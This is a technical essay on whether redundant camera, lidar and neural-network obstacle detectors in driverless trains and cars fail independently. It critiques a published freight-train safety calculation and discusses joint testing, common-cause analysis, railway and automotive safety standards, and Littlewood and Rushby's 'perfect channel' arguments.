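| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.16% |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two demands on the system per day | × 2/24 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

A demand is either an obstacle or a period of degraded camera data. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Gleirscher and colleagues justify by arguing that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train. The calculated rate is almost 300 times lower, and they conclude that such a system, using only cameras, is "already certifiable today".

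The 4% miss rate is an assumption, chosen because published results suggest that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%. The exact rate hardly affects the conclusion. If every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the same calculation would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the target. Six mediocre detectors are enough if they fail independently, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on independence.

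The paper mistakenly gives the failure rate of a single module as about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Its inputs, 0.0016 and two demands a day, give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The error doesn't affect the final result, which the paper calculates directly from the 0.0016.

Gleirscher and colleagues obtain the 0.16% from a Markov model, which represents each module as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. The model also includes faults in the sensors, the wiring and the voter, but they find that these faults hardly matter and a module's failure probability practically equals the product of its channels' miss rates. However, the model draws each channel's misses separately, so it assumes independence and is not evidence for it.

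Treating each obstacle as a single demand is cautious, because the train takes hundreds of pictures as it approaches. The extra pictures help less if the obstacle stays hard to see throughout the approach.

### Comparing reasons instead of misses

The argument for independence covers three possible causes of shared failure. Separate hardware is supposed to prevent one broken part from disabling both channels, and the cameras are supposed to detect bad weather themselves. The test is meant to rule out the third cause, that the two programs evaluate images in a similar way.

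The test uses an existing explanation method that finds the pixels essential to an image classifier's answer. The tester runs both channels on the same obstacle images in the same order and, for each image and channel, records a grid with a 1 for every essential pixel and a 0 for every other pixel. A χ² test, which compares observed counts with those expected under independence, then checks whether the two sets of grids are related. If it finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure, then test again. If it finds none, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels' misses are independent and multiply the miss rates.

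Two of the authors extended this work with colleagues later the same year in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), which explains the idea more fully. Independence there means that the channels reach their answers for different reasons, not that they are likely to give different answers. For example, one channel might recognise a vehicle on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

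This goal is sensible because the explanations could reveal a shared weakness before anyone had recorded a shared miss. For example, if both channels recognised vehicles only by their wheels, both would miss a car with its wheels hidden. The test would also need far fewer images than counting rare failures, because every image provides an explanation.

### Why different reasons are not enough

Detectors that use different features to find cars can still fail for the same reason. At dusk, a dark car may show neither its wheels nor its grille. A car a kilometre away may be only a few pixels wide, too small for either feature to be recognisable. For cars that both channels found, explanations would show the channels using different parts of the car, but both channels would miss the same dark or distant cars. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty, and using different features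 does not remove it.

Independent explanations would guarantee independent misses if each grid also showed whether its channel had missed the obstacle, for example by being blank. This is because values calculated separately from two independent quantities are also independent. But to detect dependence between the blank grids, the tester would still have to count how often both were blank, which means counting shared misses.

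A bigger problem is that two good detectors ought to fail the test. Both should rely on pixels that belong to the obstacle, so their explanations should overlap. Suppose a pixel lies on the obstacle in 100 of 1,000 images. Each channel relies on that pixel in 50 of those 100 images, chosen independently of the other channel, and in no others. If their reliance on the pixel were independent across all 1,000 images, we would expect both to use it in 2.5 images, but both use it in about 25. The χ² statistic is about 224, far above the 3.84 threshold for dependence at the usual 5% level.

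Retraining the network until this dependence disappears could make it worse, because the network could pass by relying on the background instead of the obstacle. Peleska and colleagues warn about networks that answer correctly because of something irrelevant, such as a watermark, and they require evidence that the pixels behind a correct answer show the object. That requirement conflicts with a demand for unrelated explanations.

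A tester could avoid the conflict by comparing explanations only within the obstacle's outline. The test would then check whether the channels use different parts of the obstacle, which is closer to the wheels-and-grille example. It would still not show how often both channels miss the same obstacle.

The paper also does not explain how to apply the χ² test to whole grids. Even a tiny image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible grids, so hardly any grid would occur twice and the counts would be useless. The tester would have to compare single pixels or larger regions, and the result could depend on that choice. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from the test. Passing it would not prove independence, especially after repeated retraining and retesting.

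### Fog that the cameras do not notice

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras. They argue that a camera can detect thick fog because successive images are identical and shapeless, and can detect snow or sand because the image looks like random noise. They expect at least one channel to detect and signal a fault, which stops the train. They therefore leave weather out of the independence test.

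This is a reasonable way to handle weather that blinds the cameras completely, but thinner fog can hide a distant obstacle without making the image shapeless. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 1,100 metres to stop. If visibility is two kilometres, an obstacle 1,100 metres away keeps only 12% of its contrast, while the track just ahead is still clearly visible and changes from one image to the next. Nothing in these images would trigger a fault signal from either camera, although both channels are more likely to miss the obstacle.

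Low sun, darkness and rain on the lens can have similar effects. Once the train stops automatically in the worst weather, these intermediate conditions become the main weather problem, and the calculation leaves them out. To account for them, the developers would have to measure how often both channels miss the same obstacle in haze and poor light, or show that the fault detector stops the train before either channel gets noticeably worse.

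### How much dependence the design can tolerate

The paper varies the miss rates but not the dependence between channels. The figures below are therefore not from the paper. They keep its 4% miss rate and two demands a day, assume that the voters work perfectly, and change only the dependence:

| Assumption | Failures per hour | Meets 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes |
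| Correlation of 0.1 inside each module | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Correlation of 0.4 inside each module | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| Correlation of 0.01 between modules, from a cause that makes all three miss | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| 10% of obstacles hard for all six channels | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | No |

When the modules are independent of one another, as in the second and third rows, the system can meet the target with a correlation of up to about 0.23 inside each module. Most of Nagao and Machida's pairs of neural networks would be near or above that limit. A neural network and a conventional program may be less correlated, because they differ more than two neural networks do.

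Dependence between modules raises the failure rate far more. In the fourth row, each module still misses 0.16% of obstacles, but about one in a hundred of those misses has a cause that makes all three modules fail. That is enough to bring the failure rate to 13 times the target. To meet the target, no more than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses could have such a cause.

The result also depends on where the correlation comes from. If it comes from obstacles ranging smoothly from easy to hard (following a beta distribution, a standard choice), rather than from a single shared cause, a correlation of 0.01 gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target, but a correlation of 0.02 gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is too high.

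The last row is the most realistic, because all six cameras face the same stretch of track. It applies the miss rates from the earlier example of easy and hard images (1% and 31%) to all six channels, which gives any two of them a correlation of about 0.21. If the same correlation existed only within each module, the system would fail 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour and meet the target. Extending the correlation across all six channels makes the failure rate almost 100 times higher.

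The proposed test doesn't address this. It compares the neural and conventional channels within each module, which covers only three of the fifteen possible pairs among the six channels. For the other twelve, Gleirscher and colleagues assume without a test that the modules are independent because they use different training and different software. However, the three neural networks are likely to resemble one another more than any of them resembles a conventional program.

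Dependence within a module is also easier to measure directly than dependence between modules, because channels that miss 4% of obstacles fail often enough to count. In a test with 1,000 separate obstacles and no pixel analysis, independent channels would share between one and two misses on average. Five or fewer shared misses would show with 95% confidence that the module misses less than 1.06% of obstacles, which is all the target requires if the modules are independent of one another. Testing the whole system directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss.

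### What the railway standard allows

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge a legal obstacle to certifying the system. Under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but not against design faults, software faults or imperfect training. They argue that strict development can remove the design and software faults. A trained network will still have systematic errors, so they conclude that EN 50129 alone cannot justify certification and that another standard, written for autonomous products, is also needed.

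They nevertheless borrow a rule from EN 50129 for the three modules. The modules disagree if one or two of them fail, but not if all three do. Under the rule, designers don't have to detect a triple failure if each module fails rarely enough, and these modules qualify at below 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. That is sensible if the failures are random hardware faults. For a pedestrian in poor light, however, a triple failure is what the design needs to prevent, and the low failure rate of each module doesn't show that it is rare.

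### The follow-up and later railway work

Peleska and colleagues keep the same test and final result. They correct the single-module rate to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. They also exclude trains carrying dangerous goods from fully driverless operation, because a collision could do much more harm. They note that two modules would only slightly exceed the tolerable rate. They suggest that with better channels, the train could continue when two of three modules report a clear track, which would avoid some unnecessary stops. Each channel would then have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles, even if the channels failed fully independently.

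The follow-up is inconsistent about cameras. Its chapter on system design says that no available technology is reliable enough alone and that obstacle detection requires several kinds of sensor, but its risk analysis concludes that cameras alone could be safe enough. It also mentions pairing a camera with a radar, and assumes from the outset that the two are independent even though they share causes of failure.

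Peleska and colleagues tested their method for analysing a network's internal structure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time. The shortage of railway images also makes independence harder to achieve, since developers with few images are more likely to train all three networks on the same ones.

Two later papers on driverless trains make no comparable claim of independence. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) recommends running dissimilar machine-learning components in parallel as just one of several measures, including monitoring the components during operation and checking their results against maps. It also calls for safety arguments to state how uncertain each claim is.

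*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the safety argument for a driverless regional train in the German research project safe.trAIn. The argument covers 22 concerns about AI, such as biased data and lack of robustness, and requires evidence that the developers have dealt with each relevant one. The project could not provide this evidence for some concerns, including unreliability in unusual cases. Different channels are likely to fail together in such cases, so this gap would matter for the freight-train design too.

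Siemens Mobility offers an on-board system that combines cameras with lidar, radar or both (*Perception systems for railways*). In a trial described in Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026), a train ran driverless for a full day on a test route and consistently stopped at least 15 metres from obstacles such as buffer stops and other trains. The trial shows that detection and braking work together, but because these obstacles are large and in expected places, it provides little evidence about rare cases in which different detectors miss the same object.

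Railway engineers also disagree about how safe the detectors need to be. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considers failure on 1% of demands acceptable. They also cite a study which found that human drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. At two demands a day, a 1% limit would allow about 8,000 times as many failures as the freight-train target allows. A single module with two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles could meet the 1% limit if the correlation between their misses were no higher than 0.22, and its developers could check that with a few hundred to a few thousand obstacles.

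## Evidence that can support a weaker claim than independence

Developers who can't show that two channels fail independently can still claim something weaker about them. Take a car with a camera detector and a lidar detector, each of which misses 1% of the pedestrians that matter, and suppose the car uses the "any" rule. From weakest to strongest, the developers could make four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Both miss, at most | Improvement on one channel |
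|---|---|---|---|
| The pair is no worse than its better channel | Each channel's miss rate, and proof that either channel can act alone | 1% | None |
| The pair is better by a measured factor in stated conditions | Joint tests in those conditions | 0.29% | 3.4 times |
| The error correlation is at most 0.1 | Joint tests across all conditions of use, and an analysis of common causes | 0.11% | 9 times |
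| The channels are independent | The same, with the correlation shown to be practically zero | 0.01% | 100 times |

The 0.29% is the bound for a hypothetical test in which both channels missed the same 20 of 10,000 pedestrians. The observed rate is 0.2%, and the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.29%. If the car needs a shared-miss rate below 0.5%, that is enough, and they don't need to argue that the channels fail independently.

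Even the weakest claim can fail if one channel can block the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. A car has the same weakness if its lidar channel can't trigger braking without the camera's confirmation.

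In one fixed set of conditions, a shared-miss rate and a correlation carry the same information. For this pair, a shared-miss rate of 0.29% corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. Claiming a correlation of at most 0.1 is harder because the limit is lower and has to hold for everything the car will encounter. Developers also can't reuse the old correlation figure after improving one channel, because the improvement may have removed only misses that the two didn't share.

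With miss rates this high, about 30,000 joint trials without a shared miss would show that the pair's joint miss rate is no higher than the product of the two channels' individual miss rates. However, two independent channels would rarely complete that many trials without a shared miss.

### Listing what could make both channels fail

Safety engineers call the search for common causes dependent-failure analysis. Its aim is to find any single event or cause that could defeat a required independence, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of terms from the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

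The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes cascading failures as well as common-cause failures. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. For example, a crashed camera driver can use up the memory that the lidar detector needs.

For the camera and lidar pair, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Common cause | Measure against it | Test of the measure | What may remain |
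|---|---|---|---|
| Shared power supply | A separate supply for each channel | Cut each supply in turn | Faults in wiring they still share |
| Clock error | Reject measurements that are too old | Inject delays | Delays just inside the limit |
| Fog | Drive more slowly when visibility falls | Joint tests in fog | Fog too thin to trigger the measure |
| Labels based on lidar points | Label the camera images separately | Compare the two sets of labels | People missing from both sets |
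| Parked van | Drive more slowly beside parked vehicles | Joint tests with hidden pedestrians | People who step out very late |

The last column matters most for the safety case. Separate power supplies almost eliminate one cause, whereas slowing down for fog only makes another less dangerous.

To get a probability from a list like this, the developers must estimate what share of each channel's misses comes from causes that make both miss. If that share is one in ten and the remaining misses are independent, the pair misses 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%. A correlation of 0.1 gives practically the same result, so the correlation claim means that common causes account for no more than about a tenth of each channel's misses. The list omits any cause that nobody thought of, so the estimate needs support from joint tests.

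### Joint tests split by condition

Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians in the joint test were distributed as follows. A pedestrian who fits several descriptions counts only in the lowest row that applies:

| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed by each channel | Missed by both | Shared-miss rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, nearby | 6,000 | 12 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Night | 1,500 | 24 | 4 | 0.61% |
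| Rain | 1,000 | 14 | 2 | 0.63% |
| Distant | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 0.92% |
| Partly hidden | 500 | 30 | 10 | 3.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.29% |

The improvement varies widely between conditions. Each channel misses 6% of partly hidden pedestrians, and the pair could miss as many as 3.4% of them, so the test doesn't show even a twofold improvement for this group. The overall miss rate also depends on how common each condition is. In a city where 20% of pedestrians are partly hidden instead of 5%, the pair's observed miss rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.48% with no change to either detector.

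Splitting the results also shows how much of the dependence the chosen conditions explain. The channels would share one miss if they were independent overall, and about three if they were independent within each row. They share 20, so something other than these five conditions causes most of the overlap. The developers should examine each of the 20 cases and match it to a cause listed in the dependent-failure analysis. If any case has no match, the list of causes is incomplete.

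It is also useful to split the results by direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* points out that a car can keep its overall ability to detect objects but lack it in one area around the vehicle. For example, two sensors may both cover the road ahead while only one covers a side road.

Bloomfield and colleagues encountered this problem with an experimental self-driving golf cart. Its lidar was supposed to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot, but in a laboratory test it either failed to detect an obstacle there or measured the distance poorly. The lidar detected the obstacle only after the team moved it. Their simulator had not revealed the problem, because the simulated equipment behaved as its designers had assumed.

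### Breaking a channel on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure and observe how the rest of the system responds. They might disconnect the camera, delay the lidar data or delete a correct detection. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in a simulator to make a car's main detector miss obstacles and check that a backup responds.

This is good evidence that either channel can act alone and that one channel's failure doesn't cause the other to fail, but poor evidence about how often both miss the same pedestrian. Suppose testers delete the camera's detections of 100 randomly chosen pedestrians. The lidar detector will miss about one of them, since it misses 1% of pedestrians overall. But in the joint test, it missed 20 of the 100 pedestrians that the camera detector actually missed. Random deletion picks mostly easy pedestrians,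 so it makes the channels look independent even when they aren't.

Injecting simulated fog into both sensors' data is more realistic, but it doesn't show how often such fog occurs. Bloomfield and colleagues also caution that limitations of fault injection found in earlier research on software with one main channel and one checking channel may apply to self-driving vehicles.

### Separate data, labels and teams

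Bloomfield and colleagues worked on the golf cart as part of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on the safety of self-driving vehicles. Their guidance is that developers should not assume independent failures, and should consider the correlation between failures using experimental data where possible. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, a version of the guidance published by the University of York, recommend several ways to make channels differ:

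- different software tools for developing the networks
- different network architectures
- different training data
- sensors from different manufacturers, on separate channels
- a testing team that is independent of the development team

Separate labelling teams could also go on this list, because two networks trained on different images can still learn the same omissions if their labellers followed the same instructions.

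These measures are a reason to expect fewer shared misses, but they don't show how many fewer. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from experiments with conventional software that adding a second, diverse program typically reduces the failure probability by a factor of ten to a hundred. For two detectors that each fail 1% of the time, a hundredfold reduction would give the 0.01% joint failure rate expected under independence. Many of the programs in those experiments failed far less often than 1% of the time, so a larger reduction was possible before reaching independence. The developers therefore shouldn't apply the range to their own pair.

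Keeping channels different also takes continued work, because retraining can undo the differences. The TIGARS team retrained a neural network that classified computer-network sessions as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. These new errors were less than 0.5% of the sessions but nearly half of the retrained network's errors.

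Suppose retraining halves the camera detector's misses from 100 to 50, and 25 of the 50 are new. In the worst case, the lidar detector also misses those 25 pedestrians, and the original 20 shared misses remain. Shared misses then rise from 20 to 45, even though the camera detector misses half as many pedestrians as before. Bloomfield and colleagues raise the same concern about a camera network that used to compensate for a weakness in the lidar. They didn't test whether this happens, but they found nothing to rule it out.

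### What disagreement logs leave out

Cars on the road can record every case in which one channel reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't. Such logs are cheap and cover far more driving than a labelled test, but they can't contain a pedestrian whom both channels missed. If the cars met the same 10,000 pedestrians as in the joint test, the log would show:

| | Lidar reports | Lidar misses |
|---|---|---|
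| **Camera reports** | 9,820 | 80 |
| **Camera misses** | 80 | Not recorded |

The missing number is 20, but the log would be the same if it were zero or 200. Biologists' standard method for estimating how many animals they never caught would put the missing number at 80 × 80 / 9,820, which is less than one. But the method assumes that the two ways of catching animals are independent, so it can't provide evidence of independence.

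A fall in disagreements doesn't necessarily mean the detectors have improved either. Suppose each detector still misses 100 pedestrians after a software update, but the number they both miss rises from 20 to 60. Disagreements in the log would fall from 160 to 80 even though shared misses had tripled.

To count shared misses, the developers need a reference other than the two channels, such as radar, a roadside sensor or a person who labels the recordings. Later video frames can also reveal shared misses. If both channels first report a pedestrian at 20 metres, software can trace the person back through the recording and find that both should have reported them at 50 metres. The reference has to work where the two channels fail. If a roadside camera finds only half of the pedestrians whom both channels missed, the estimated shared-miss rate will be half the true rate.

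Disagreements also need to be checked against another source, because an object reported by only one channel may be a false alarm, and two channels can't form a majority. Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart handled disagreements about distance by trusting the lidar more and using its stereo camera as a check. That may work while driving, but applying the same rule to a log would treat the lidar's errors as correct.

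### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with diversity mainly by splitting safety requirements. It grades requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer can give redundant requirements to two elements and develop each to a lower grade if the elements have "sufficient independence". If they don't, both requirements keep the original grade, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Splitting doesn't relax the requirements for random hardware failures, and the final safety reviews remain at the original grade.

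ISO's definition of this kind of splitting sets no numerical limit on correlation. The part of the standard that covers splitting also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works without a malfunction. It therefore largely excludes cases where two detectors are working normally but both miss a pedestrian in poor light. An argument that satisfies ISO 26262 might cover power supplies, processors and software faults thoroughly without addressing the most likely shared misses. The same 2019 paper proposes extending dependent-failure analysis to the performance limits of sensors and perception algorithms.

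Developers may also assume independence when they divide a performance target between channels. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an engineer describes using several sensors and algorithms so that all of them are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian, which allows "reasonable requirements on every perception component". If a pair must miss no more than 0.01% of pedestrians, multiplying the channels' miss rates suggests that each can miss 1%. In the joint test, each channel meets that 1% requirement, but the pair's miss rate is 20 times its limit.

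ISO 21448:2022 applies more directly to missed pedestrians because it isn't limited to malfunctions. It allows less testing for redundant systems, though Betschinske and colleagues warn about dependence between the channels.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. According to ISO's August 2024 draft, AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. It covers redundant designs in an annex of guidance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that developers have already turned the vehicle's overall risk target into error rates for the AI component. With a pair of detectors, that step may have involved multiplying their error rates as if they failed independently.

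UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, puts more emphasis on the safety argument itself. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reports that the standard requires rigorous justification of safety claims and identifies specific problems with neural networks, such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks. A developer who claims independence would have to justify it, but the results of a joint test could justify the weaker claim of a threefold improvement at night.

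The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current, but ISO has marked the part on splitting requirements for revision. Its replacement was still a working draft in March 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 has also been due for revision since February 2026.

### A second channel that may be perfect

In one situation, multiplying probabilities is justified without evidence that failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby based their argument on the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, and regulators allowed it to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that it contains no design faults.

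Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they assign a probability to the channel being imperfect. Let p be the probability that main channel A fails on a demand, and q the probability that backup B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, so the system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
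2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A fails.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of A on one demand doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p × q

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels is wrong because a hard demand makes both more likely to fail. Here, a hard demand can make A more likely to fail, but it can't introduce a fault into B. If B is imperfect, the worst-case assumption in the second step already covers any tendency for it to fail on the same demands as A.

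For the car, suppose a simple lidar-based obstacle check replaces the lidar detector, and its developers can justify a 1% probability that it is imperfect. The camera detector still misses 1% of pedestrians, so the bound is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Two independent 1% detectors would give the same figure, but here it is an average over two possibilities: a 99% probability that the pair never misses a pedestrian, and a 1% probability that it misses up to 1% of them. A fleet of identical cars would not average these out, because if the check has a fault, every car has it.

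In practice, nobody knows p and q exactly, and evidence about one can affect beliefs about the other. If A fails in testing, for example, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood requirements that also apply to B. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C for faults common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p × q

They consider 10⁻⁵ a plausible value for C, in line with a recommended limit for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear power. With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p and q to 10⁻⁴ lowers their product to 10⁻⁸, but C keeps the total just above 10⁻⁵.

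Another approach, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that the camera detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians, and 90% confident that the check has no more than a 1% probability of being imperfect, they can be 85% confident in the 0.01% bound. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one so unlikely to fail that it is practically perfect.

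### Why a learned detector does not qualify

A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians is certainly imperfect, so q equals 1. The bound becomes p × 1, or 1%, which is just the claim that the pair is no worse than its better channel. Littlewood and Rushby hold that one failure during final testing invalidates the claim of perfection, and that the developers then have to replace the whole channel instead of patching it.

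A neural network that had passed every test would still lack other evidence, such as a precise specification and a proof that the software meets it. Nobody has specified exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues add that checking even simple properties of neural networks is computationally very hard, and that researchers have managed it only for small sets of inputs.

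### Where a simple obstacle check might qualify

Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid an obstacle without recognising what it is. They list four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after changing how it classified the person.

Their backup uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles and groups the latter into objects. It involves no training, and its behaviour is simple enough to analyse. The analysis aims to produce a rule for what the algorithm will always detect. In a simplified example, it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

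y ≥ ax + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. If a is 0.005 and b is zero, the check always detects an obstacle 10 cm high within 20 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 46 km/h. Below that speed, the developers could argue that the check prevents collisions with stationary obstacles of that size even if the neural detector misses them.

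The guarantee holds only under the stated conditions. Littlewood and Rushby require the whole channel to be perfect, including its sensors, and even a flawless algorithm can't find a pedestrian whose dark coat returns no lidar echo in fog. The developers would have to show that the car stays out of such conditions, or accept that the channel is imperfect. They would also have to keep the obstacle check separate from the main software and able to apply the brakes on its own.

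False alarms are a further obstacle. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor of this kind can't be simple enough to verify, catch real dangers, and avoid stopping the car needlessly all at once. In snow, a simple lidar check may brake for snowflakes. A crude filter that removes them may also remove real obstacles, and a more sophisticated filter is harder to verify.

The argument therefore suits a slow shuttle in a fenced yard better than a car on a motorway. The shuttle needs to see only a few metres ahead, its operator can suspend service in snow or fog, and an unnecessary stop does little harm. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* allows such designs. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), one of the report's redundancy patterns backs up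 a machine-learning component with a function that uses no AI. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's redundancy patterns for road vehicles.
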